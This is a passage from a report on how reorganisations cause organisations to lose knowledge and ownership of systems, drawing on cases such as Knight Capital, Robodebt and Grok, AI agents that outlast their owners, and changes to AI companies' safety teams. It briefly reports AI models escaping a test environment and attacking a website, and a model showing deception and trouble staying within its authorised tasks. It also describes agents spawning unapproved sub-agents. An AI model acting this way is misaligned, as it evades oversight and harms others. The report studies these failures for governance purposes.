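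He also draws on research on companies by Pablo de Holan, who argues that managers should sometimes deliberately dismantle old routines, because staff adopt new ones only in part while the old ones remain. Similarly, staff who have learned to correct for one AI model's mistakes may keep doing so after it is replaced by a model that doesn't make them, and so add errors of their own.

Stark concludes that public services need some amnesia but should keep the reasons behind their everyday practices. He doesn't say how to measure the right amount, which he thinks depends on the setting. His distinction between a practice and the reason for it is still useful. The benefits agency could safely have forgotten how to run the postcode model it rejected, as long as it remembered why it had rejected it. But it had to remember its promise to the ombudsman, because forgetting an obligation does not end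 it.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme lost knowledge of how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make more Fogbank. The weapons complex had last produced it in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, the NNSA had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities.

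The NNSA knew this from the start and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make. The factory started work about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons and restored some of it only in 2004. It had already shelved the substitute in 2000 because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, computer models could not yet show that the substitute would behave identically, and the NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank, having made it before.

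In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort named Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The GAO put the extra cost at $69m: $22m to fix production, $23m to develop the substitute after all, and $24m to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

The GAO criticised the NNSA mainly for managing a known risk badly. The NNSA had itself warned, in a lessons-learned report on another warhead, the W87, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. In official answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, the NNSA described the difficulties as normal when anyone starts to produce a complex material, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

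Fogbank therefore shows that an organisation can recover lost knowledge, but the effort required depends on how soon it starts. Relearning how an AI system behaves should usually be quicker, since engineers can run thousands of tests in a day. However, an AI system keeps deciding real cases while its new owners work out how it behaves, whereas the NNSA had stopped making Fogbank while it relearned the process.

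### Counting the people who know

Software researchers try to measure the risk of losing knowledge before anyone leaves. Their best-known measure is the truck factor, or bus factor. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines it as the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project got into serious trouble. A widely used method by Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimates who is expert in each file from the project's editing history. It counts the project as in trouble once more than half of its files have no expert left.

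In a project with ten files, A alone understands four, B alone understands another two, and C and D both understand the remaining four. If A leaves, 40 per cent of the files have no expert, which is the largest loss any one departure can cause. If A and B both leave, 60 per cent have no expert, so the truck factor is 2.

Avelino's method uses a shortcut that would give a different answer here. It repeatedly removes whoever is expert in the most files, checking the total each time. A, C and D are each expert in four files, so it would remove all three before reaching B and report a truck factor of 3. The shortcut can make a project look safer than it is when someone, like the analyst at the benefits agency, has written little but holds knowledge that nobody else has.

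*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) found that 65 per cent of the software systems it examined had a truck factor of 2 or less. When the researchers checked their results with developers from 67 systems, 84 per cent of those who gave a valid answer agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors. Only 53 per cent responded at all positively to the estimated truck factor. The developers rated documentation as the most effective protection against losing key people.

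*Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) cites research on 1,932 open-source projects, 16 per cent of which had lost all their key engineers. Other engineers continued the work in only 41 per cent of those. This survival rate may not apply to companies, which can instruct or hire somebody to take over, as volunteer projects cannot.

The truck factor describes a project at one moment. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) estimates how much knowledge a project might lose in a bad quarter. It adapts value at risk, which banks use to estimate how large an unusually bad loss could be. A file counts as abandoned when people who have left were the last to change at least 90 per cent of its lines. Knowledge at risk is the number of abandoned files that a project is expected to exceed in only one quarter out of twenty. Expected shortfall is the average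 loss in those worst quarters.

They applied both measures to a product of the telecommunications company Avaya and to Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Nassif and Robillard later repeated the analysis on Chromium and seven other open-source projects in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*.

| Project | Source | Average files lost per quarter | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall |
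|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya product | Rigby and colleagues | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chromium | Rigby and colleagues | 194 | 444 | 709 |
| Chromium, repeated | Nassif and Robillard | 268 | 682 | 700 |
| Linux | Nassif and Robillard | 297 | 577 | 1,218 |
| Kodi, a media player | Nassif and Robillard | 134 | 397 | 1,069 |

In the original Chromium figures, knowledge at risk was 2.3 times the average loss and expected shortfall was 3.6 times. Across the eight projects in the later study, expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the average. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chromium, and they estimated a one-in-twenty quarter by fitting a curve to those few points. The pattern is more reliable, since all eight projects in the later study had some quarters much worse than their average. An organisation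 that plans for average turnover will be unprepared for those quarters.

Both studies assume that only the last person to change a line understands it. This ignores people who reviewed the code or wrote its documentation, as Nassif and Robillard acknowledge. It also ignores anyone who read the code later. However, the researchers found that actual losses were generally smaller than in simulations where random developers left, possibly because the most committed developers are less likely to leave. A reorganisation could remove that protection, because when managers abolish a unit, its most committed members may leave with everyone else.

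Abandoned files also tend to stay in use. In five of the eight projects, more than half of them remained abandoned for at least two years. Rigby and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by using the editing history to suggest successors. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a review on the software research-summary site It Will Never Work in Theory, reports that they compared their suggestions with the people who later worked on the files and concluded that better choices could cut the median loss by about 25 per cent. The reviewer doubted that file changes capture knowledge accurately but had no better measure. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies, because the familiar remedies work only if an organisation adapts them to its circumstances.

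File counts miss much of the important knowledge about an AI system, such as knowledge of its training data, its threshold and the cases it gets wrong. A person can know all of this without having edited any code. An organisation could do the same calculation with questions instead of files, by listing ten things a regulator might ask about the system and noting who could answer each one.

### Staff changes and software faults

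The truck factor and knowledge at risk estimate who knows what, while other research examines whether changes in staff and structure are associated with worse software. *Organizational volatility and its effects on software defects* (Mockus, 2010) compared organisational changes around developers on a large software project with the faults that customers later reported. Software quality was significantly lower close to an organisational change. Departures were associated with lower quality, but arrivals had no effect.

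Mockus's result comes from a project at Avaya, which was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and where layoffs were common, according to *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015). The setting is therefore close to the one this report covers, but the company's wider troubles may have caused some of the faults. Nassif and Robillard cite another study in which people leaving a project was associated with lower quality, while movement within the project had no statistically significant link to it. If that holds more widely, a reorganisation that moves people within the organisation may do less harm than one that makes them redundant, because their old colleagues can still ask them questions.

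In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied the 3,404 components of Microsoft's Windows Vista, which together had more than 50 million lines of code. They recorded which components failed in the first six months after release. They described the organisation behind each component with eight measures, including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had since left the company, how far down the hierarchy a single manager's team accounted for three-quarters of the edits, and how many separate parts of the company had contributed.

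The researchers fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the components and used it to predict which of the others were prone to failure. They repeated this with 50 random splits and compared the results with those of models that used traditional measures of the code. In the table, precision is the share of components a model flagged that were prone to failure, and recall is the share of failure-prone components that it flagged.

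| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

All eight organisational measures improved the prediction, including the number of people who had left. The researchers counted leavers because a successor may not know the reasoning behind a design or a past bug fix. Even at a company with plenty of experienced staff, few people had worked on any one part of the product for long. On average, 31 engineers worked on an older Vista component, and only two of them had worked on the same component in Windows Server 2003.

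The study covers one product, and it measures the shape of an organisation, not the effect of changing it. Organisational shape may also not cause the failures, since a difficult component may attract engineers from all over the company and then fail because it was difficult. Still, the result gives managers a reason to look at who has worked on a system when deciding where to expect trouble. A reorganisation changes several of the eight measures at once.

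### Code that no person wrote

All these measures are based on the assumption that whoever wrote a line of code once understood it. AI coding tools weaken that assumption, because a developer can accept working code without learning why it works. In the ten-file example, suppose that A and B had pasted their six files from an AI tool without studying them. More than half of the files would then have no expert even before anyone left, so the project's truck factor would be zero.

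Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, examined how much this could distort the estimates. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for files in which developers had left links to their ChatGPT conversations, and compared the code in the two. In about three-quarters of the pairs, at least one line matched exactly. They then simulated heavier use of AI in 24 prominent projects by treating a share of the added lines as ChatGPT's work in 10 to 50 per cent of each developer's files. Most of these scenarios measurably changed the estimates of who was expert in what.

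Their expertise score shows what such a change amounts to:

score = 5.282 + 0.232 ln(1 + lines added) + 0.362 (if the developer created the file) − 0.288 ln(lines in the file) − 0.194 ln(1 + days since the developer last changed it)

A developer who creates a 200-line file today and writes every line scores 5.35. If ChatGPT wrote 150 of the lines and those are not counted, the score falls to 5.03. If ChatGPT wrote all 200, the score is 4.12, slightly below the 4.20 of a developer who wrote the whole file and then did not touch it for a year.

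Nobody knows whether that rate is right. Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from code they copy, citing research on students and evidence that retyping a solution helps people learn it, but they did not test this on working programmers. A careful developer may study generated code closely. AI tools can also explain code on request, which makes it less important for any one person to know how it works.

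At least one person once knew why handwritten code took the form it did, even if that person has since left, but with generated code, anyone involved may never have known. The developer knew what they had asked for, but perhaps nobody noticed the choice between one method and another.

Whether AI tools could recover lost reasons depends on which of Pollitt's kinds of forgetting has occurred. A language model can search a large archive quickly, so it should help when staff cannot find a record or do not know that it exists. If nobody wrote the decision down, or somebody deleted the file, the model can only suggest a likely reason. A regulator who asks why an agency set its error limit at 40 wants the actual reason, and a likely one is easy to believe even when it is wrong. Corbett and colleagues, drawing on the organisation theorist Barbara Czarniawska, observe that people judge an account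 of the past by whether its plot makes sense, and language models are very good at producing plausible accounts. An organisation could check how far to trust such a tool by asking it to explain decisions whose makers are still there to correct it, much as a handover test checks a new owner's understanding.

The surest way to keep the reasons for generated code is to save the request and the conversation that produced it. The developers in Cury and Avelino's study put links to these conversations in their files, but the conversations themselves stayed on OpenAI's website. OpenAI introduced such links in May 2023. Of the 2,036 links the researchers followed after a search in November 2024, 172 no longer worked.

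## How a running system loses its owner

An organisation can keep good records of an AI system, and the staff who understand it, and still have nobody who answers for it. This happens when the owner's job moves or disappears while the system keeps running. Nobody has to make a serious mistake, because everyone can do their own job properly without anyone looking after the system as a whole.

### From a named owner to none

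When the head of claims checking at the fictional benefits agency moved to the finance division, the personnel system recorded it within days, because her salary depended on it. Nobody updated the register of AI systems, because nothing so urgent depended on it. Registering her team as the owner instead would not have helped, because "Claims Checking" would still have looked like a complete entry after the new department abolished the team.

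Next, warnings stop reaching people. Suppose the software emails the old team's shared mailbox whenever the language model cannot read a claimant's letter. If the IT directorate closes the mailbox, the messages bounce back to an address that only a machine uses, but if the mailbox stays open, they pile up unread. Leaving it open is probably worse, because a bounced message leaves an error in a log, where an engineer may find it.

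Meanwhile the system keeps its access and funding. It logs in to the claims database through an account that IT created for the software, so changes to the owner's personal account do not affect it. A finance clerk pays the supplier's invoice after checking that the contract is still running and the amount looks right. The clerk has no reason to ask who is accountable for the system's results.

By now the system is orphaned, although on paper it still has a named owner, an authorised account and a current contract. The gap is found only when somebody asks the named owner a question she can no longer answer, usually because a claimant has complained or an auditor has picked the system for review. At the benefits agency, finding the gap took seven months.

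### Why the software keeps running

A computer system can keep running without an accountable owner, as long as it has things like electricity, valid passwords and paid-up licences. The people planning a merger also work hard to ensure nothing essential lapses on the first day, because claimants need their money. This protects the public, but it also prevents the small breakdowns that might have led someone to ask whose system it was.

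A system stays on unless someone decides to switch it off, and that person will get the blame if payments stop. An official who suspects that nobody owns a system may not know what else depends on it, so leaving it alone looks like the cautious choice. An organisation can reverse this default by pausing any system that nobody claims by a set date.

Old departments can also remain in the records that control access to a system. *When moving the machinery of government, watch out for the technology spaghetti* (daverog, 2026) explains why, drawing on experience of working in the British justice system. Databases often identify users by email address, which determines what each user can see or change. If a merged department gives everyone a new address, it has to update all of those databases, which can cost a large department millions of pounds. It can avoid the expense by keeping the old addresses,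 but then the access lists still refer to the abolished department. A new owner may find that only accounts from an organisation that no longer exists can change the system's settings.

The number of systems makes this hard to sort out by hand. From memory, daverog says the Ministry of Justice has about 400 large information systems and tens of thousands of smaller ones, down to single spreadsheets. At two days each, one official would need 800 working days, or more than three years, to establish who answers for the large systems. A tool that one team had built for itself with a rented language model would probably be among the smaller systems, which the official would not have started on.

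The same article reports that merged departments' systems can stay separate for many years, and suggests moving departmental boundaries gradually instead of in occasional upheavals. Small moves would disrupt the technology less, but they would be continual, and the Antwerp findings on repeated reorganisation do not settle whether staff would cope with them better.

### Dormant code at Knight Capital

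Part of a system can lose its owner while the rest is fully staffed. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460m because an unused piece of its software started running again. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

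Knight used an automated router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was complete, but this had no effect for seven years because nothing triggered the function.

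In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

When the market opened on 1 August, the flag activated the old code on the eighth server. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of its own and made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The loss averaged more than $10m a minute.

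Knight had received warnings. Between about 8am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up on their monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the firm's limits and could not stop the orders. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

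Knowledge failed first, because nobody working on the new code realised that the old code was still there and could no longer stop itself. Authority failed next, because Knight's engineers were technically able to disconnect the router but the firm had no procedure for when to do so. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Ownership failed only in part. Knight had staff running the router, but the SEC identified nobody responsible for the unused code inside it.

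Obligations were weak too. A rule in force since 2011 required brokers to control the risks of their automated access to the markets and to keep a written description of those controls. Knight knew about the rule, but its description still omitted important systems a year later. Its reviewers spent much of their time completing and correcting the description, and never considered the risk of old code left on the servers. Auditors can find an orphaned system only if they look beyond the organisation's own list. The forum did work, as the SEC investigated and Knight paid $12m to settle the charges.

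The SEC did not find that reorganisation caused this failure, and Knight did not merge with GETCO, another trading firm, until eleven months later. The case is a useful parallel for orphaned systems because of its time scale. A component that nobody looks after can sit harmlessly for years until someone changes something next to it, and a merger brings many such changes at once.

### Legal advice in the Robodebt scheme

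The Australian government's Robodebt scheme always had a department running it, but a legal obligation became detached from the system. Two departments shared responsibility for benefits. The Department of Social Services handled policy and law, while the Department of Human Services made payments and recovered overpayments.

From 2015 Human Services used an automated check that took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had correctly reported no income. The department would then ask for money back unless they could show that the figure was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that this method was inaccurate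 and did not comply with the law, which bases benefits on fortnightly income.

Social Services saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In October 2014 officials from Social Services and Human Services discussed the idea, and the heads of the two departments signed an agreement that promised shared management information and cooperative problem solving. On 7 November a policy official at Social Services advised colleagues that averaging was not consistent with the legislation, and on 18 December the department's lawyers gave formal advice to similar effect in one sentence. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official had written that they would need to "close the loop" with Human Services once they had the lawyers' answer, but nobody did so before Christmas. Human Services had already drafted its proposal.

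Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, remarked at a hearing reported by the broadcaster SBS that Social Services had legal advice on matching income data and had not given it to Human Services. That was true in 2014, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Human Services had probably learned of the objection by mid-January 2015, perhaps in a telephone call on 12 January. Human Services' own draft briefing for ministers, dated 15 January, acknowledged that the scheme would need a change of policy and might need a change in the law.

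The warning then disappeared from the documents. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes how, by 23 January, a manager at Human Services had removed every mention of averaging and of the need for new legislation from the draft. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that promised "no change to how income is assessed". One Social Services manager had advised strongly against the scheme while filling in for a more senior colleague, but by March he had returned to his usual post and no longer took part in the decision.

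Some Human Services staff believed that nothing had changed, because the department had long used averaging as a last resort. But compliance officers had previously looked for payslips and contacted employers before averaging a person's income. The inquiry accepted that averaging could be reasonable when other evidence showed that the income was steady. The automated system averaged income without the search for evidence that had justified doing so. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff had worked out by hand.

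The Commonwealth Ombudsman, as the forum, could still have caught this through the inquiry it began in January 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy head of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply. It also found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 about income averaging. It referred neither person for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the government went on raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

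The obligation was therefore lost first, when the legal requirement disappeared from the document that authorised the system. The forum failed because the Ombudsman received misleading answers. Knowledge of the law existed throughout, but mostly in the department that did not run the system. Human Services kept its authority over the system, as it showed by pausing the scheme in early 2017. Ownership was unclear. The Goulburn Post reports that the inquiry found confusion between the agencies about their responsibilities, and a "chasm" between the two departments.

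Robodebt is closer to a parallel than to an example of reorganisation doing harm, though that depends on what counts as a reorganisation. The newspaper quotes the inquiry's view that many of the failures "can be traced to features of the APS structure", meaning the Australian Public Service. That describes a lasting division between two departments, not a recent change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission put more weight on other causes, including the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly, and a rushed timetable. Robodebt is still a warning for anyone planning to split a department, because a split can create the same kind of boundary, with a system on one side and the people who know its legal limits on the other.

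The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agreement between the two departments require them to disclose legal advice to each other wherever their work overlaps. It also wanted them to finish draft advice within three months or record why they had not. Both recommendations are more specific than the general promises to cooperate in the 2014 agreement. Sharing the advice itself leaves less room for rewording it, though neither rule would stop an official determined to hide something.

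### Superseded instructions in Grok

The AI case is the least well documented of the three. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation from a thread on X. According to the company, it changed code that feeds into the chatbot at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought back "deprecated instructions", which the company had superseded but not deleted, and these altered how Grok interpreted users' posts.

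Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds xAI's explanation that the update made Grok draw directly on existing posts, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3pm the next day. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published Grok's new standing instructions.

The fault resembles Knight's, since in both cases an unrelated change reactivated something that the company believed it had retired. The failures differed mainly in how they could be detected. Knight's router bought more shares than customers had ordered, an error that a computer could have caught. Grok was still producing fluent replies, so somebody had to read them and judge that they were unacceptable. This took about 16 hours at xAI, compared with 45 minutes at Knight, although the harm was of a very different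 kind. An AI system can go badly wrong while every technical measure of its health looks normal, so it depends more than ordinary software on an owner who checks its output.

Knowledge is the only link that clearly broke, because whoever made the update did not expect the old instructions to return. Someone still had authority over the system, although it took most of a day to use it. The company did not name an owner for the old instructions, and it apologised to the public, which can object but cannot make a company answer questions. The public is not a forum by Bovens's definition, at least until a regulator or a court takes up the matter.

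xAI had merged with X in March 2025, so a reorganisation had recently taken place, but the company blamed the update and not the merger. Its explanation is also its own account of its own failure, and on 9 July Musk had offered a different emphasis, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both may be true, since a chatbot that follows its users too readily is more dangerous when old instructions direct it towards their posts. The case is best treated as a parallel until there is evidence of who was looking after the old instructions and whether the merger had moved them.

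### Agents that outlast the people who set them up

Robodebt and Knight's router each did one kind of task. An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading a letter, looking up a claim, changing a record and sending a reply. It needs permission for each step, and how it gets that permission determines what happens when its owner leaves.

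Some agents act through an employee's own account. If the employee resigns, IT normally closes the account and the agent stops. That may be inconvenient, but someone learns that the agent existed. If the employee only changes jobs, as most people do in a merger, the account stays open. The agent can keep working with her old permissions, and the logs will show her name beside actions that she did not take and may not know about. An access key issued separately to the agent can cause the same problem even after she has left, unless somebody cancels it.

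Other agents have accounts of their own, which makes the logs more accurate because they show that a machine acted. But organisations usually close accounts when the personnel department reports that someone has left, and a machine has no leaving date. Its account can therefore stay open through every reorganisation unless someone has tied it to a person whose move will trigger a check. When an agent stops because its owner has resigned, engineers may also be tempted to move it to a shared account. This can get the agent running again in minutes, but it removes the one sign that the agent had lost its owner.

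Agents can also create other agents. In the benefits agency, suppose the head of claims checking had set up one agent to write to claimants. It starts three more, one for each region, and each of those starts another to check addresses. There are now seven agents, but she has approved only one. A simple rule could make her the owner of all seven, since the other six descend from the one she set up. But the rule works only if every agent keeps a record of which agent created it. If the regional agents' records disappear when the employment service's computers replace the agency's, no one can trace the three address checkers to her or to anyone else. If all seven share one account, the logs may record their activity as that of a single agent.

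An ownerless agent can do more damage than an ownerless scoring model. At the benefits agency, a member of staff still stood between the model's errors and the claimant, but an agent may send the letter or change the record itself. It can also keep finding new work for as long as its instructions tell it to, whereas Knight's old code did nothing until a change elsewhere triggered it.

Any count of ownerless agents depends on what counts as an owner. The easy method is to compare the list of agents with the list of current staff and count the agents whose owner has left. This would miss the head of claims checking, who still works for the department and is still named on the register. A better method is to ask each named owner whether they accept responsibility for the agent and can stop it, and to treat silence as a no. This would give a higher number, but it would still miss any agent that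 isn't on the list.

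## Moving or dissolving the teams that check AI models

The benefits agency rented its language model, so it relied on the supplier to test the model before release. AI companies employ teams to do this work. Some look for dangerous abilities in new models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Others study how to keep models under control, or compare planned products with the company's published principles. These teams act as an internal forum for a model's developers, and can sometimes delay its release. AI companies reorganise these teams too, as OpenAI and Google both did in the summer of 2026.

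### What a checking team can lose

A team that checks AI models needs independence from the people who build them, access to the models, some power to delay a release, and a view of all the risks together. A reorganisation can remove any of these even if the team keeps its name and all its staff.

A safety team's independence depends largely on who sets its budget and its members' pay. If the safety team and a research team report to different executives and disagree about a launch, the chief executive has to decide, and several people know about the decision. If one executive runs both teams, she can settle the dispute alone. She may do this sooner and better because she understands both sides, but she is also responsible for the launch date, and her superiors may never learn that the safety team objected.

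Besides permission to use the model, testers need early versions of it, enough computing time to run their tests, and colleagues who will tell them what has changed. Much of this access depends on people knowing one another. Testers who work beside the developers hear that a new version is coming, but after a move they may not hear of it until it is finished.

A head of safety's power to delay a release may come from a formal rule requiring their approval, or from the chief executive's trust in them personally. A successor does not inherit that trust with the job.

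A company is most likely to overlook the combined risk of a model when it divides a team by subject. Suppose three specialists assess a new model, one for biological risks, one for cyberattacks, and one for the danger that the model could speed up its own development. Each will approve a release if the chance of serious harm in their own subject is below 5 per cent. Each estimates 4 per cent, so all three approve. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of these harms occurs is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent. Each specialist applied the limit correctly, but a team with an overall limit of 10 per cent would have stopped the release. Real assessments rarely produce such exact figures, but three verdicts of "just acceptable" can hide the same problem. The risks can also interact, since a model that is good at breaking into computers might steal the biological data it lacks.

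### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has reorganised its safety teams at least five times since May 2024.

| Date | Team | Its work | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more intelligent than people | Folded the work into its wider research |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for more capable AI | Dissolved the team when its head left |
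| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Turning safety principles into daily practice | Dissolved the team after 16 months |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Alignment work and tests for dangerous abilities | Put the safety teams under an executive whose post also covers research |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | Divided the work by subject, but denied disbanding the team |

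OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in mid-2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

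The promise was loosely worded, which makes the shortfall harder to measure. OpenAI could have argued that it had four years to deliver and that the team lasted less than one. But delivering at an even pace would have given the team about 5 per cent in the first year, and it received well below that if both figures refer to the same stock of computers.

Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) relayed Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research. By August, nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as any person, had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The promise of computing power had three years left, but the team that could have asked for the rest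 no longer existed. Reorganisation can therefore remove the people an obligation was meant to benefit, as well as the owner who was supposed to meet it.

OpenAI's next two closures involved less prominent teams. The AGI Readiness team ended when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, left after six years at the company. The Mission Alignment team had six members, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which is a weak source for anything beyond such details. Both teams worked mainly on broad questions, such as whether the company was keeping to its principles, rather than on testing models, so closing them probably removed no check from any particular release. These questions have no deadline, so they are easy to drop once they are no team's main task.

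In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised the teams that test its models. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke was leaving. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng, and his work included evaluating models for dangerous abilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

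OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report as saying that responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned sale of shares to the public. Some weeks earlier, its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

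OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

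Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one subject, but they disagree about what to call the arrangement. OpenAI responds to the worry about the combined view by saying that Jain sees everything. That may be enough if she has the time and staff to compare the specialists' results, and if her job includes setting an overall limit. If she only collects three separate approvals, the company has the problem shown in the arithmetic above, whatever it calls the team. She also became responsible for all three subjects within weeks of taking over the wider safety organisation.

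One later event suggests that safety staff still had real influence. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain, whom Reuters described as the safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

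Shelving a flagship model is expensive, especially for a company preparing to sell shares. OpenAI did so less than three months after placing safety under research, so the new reporting line did not stop an unwelcome result from reaching someone who could act on it. A named person also gave the reason publicly. These facts make it harder to argue that the reorganisation had left the safety teams powerless.

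It is less clear how much power Jain has. She may have made the decision herself, or she may have advised Glaese or the chief executive, who could have decided otherwise. The model also failed on alignment, while Preparedness dealt mainly with what a model could help people do, such as making weapons or attacking computers. A well-behaved model might still be dangerous in those ways, and the July change affected the specialists who test for that.

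Repeated reorganisation may affect staff in ways that are not visible from any single decision, even a good one. Norwegian civil servants in often-reorganised agencies were more likely to hold back their concerns, though nobody has tested whether the same is true of engineers at an AI company. OpenAI has changed the head of its safety organisation twice since 2024, and each new head has to learn which colleagues tend to raise problems early and which tend to keep quiet.

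### Google's responsibility team

In the same summer, Google kept its team together but moved it away from the people who build the models. The team, AI Responsibility, has about 90 people and belonged to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the company's Gemini models. It tests the models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report, based on an internal email, that the team would join Google's global affairs division, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy.

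Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over safety across its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said that its work would not change, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a news item on the Russian site iXBT. She said it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing infrastructure and its number of staff, and that the company would continue to support publication of the team's research.

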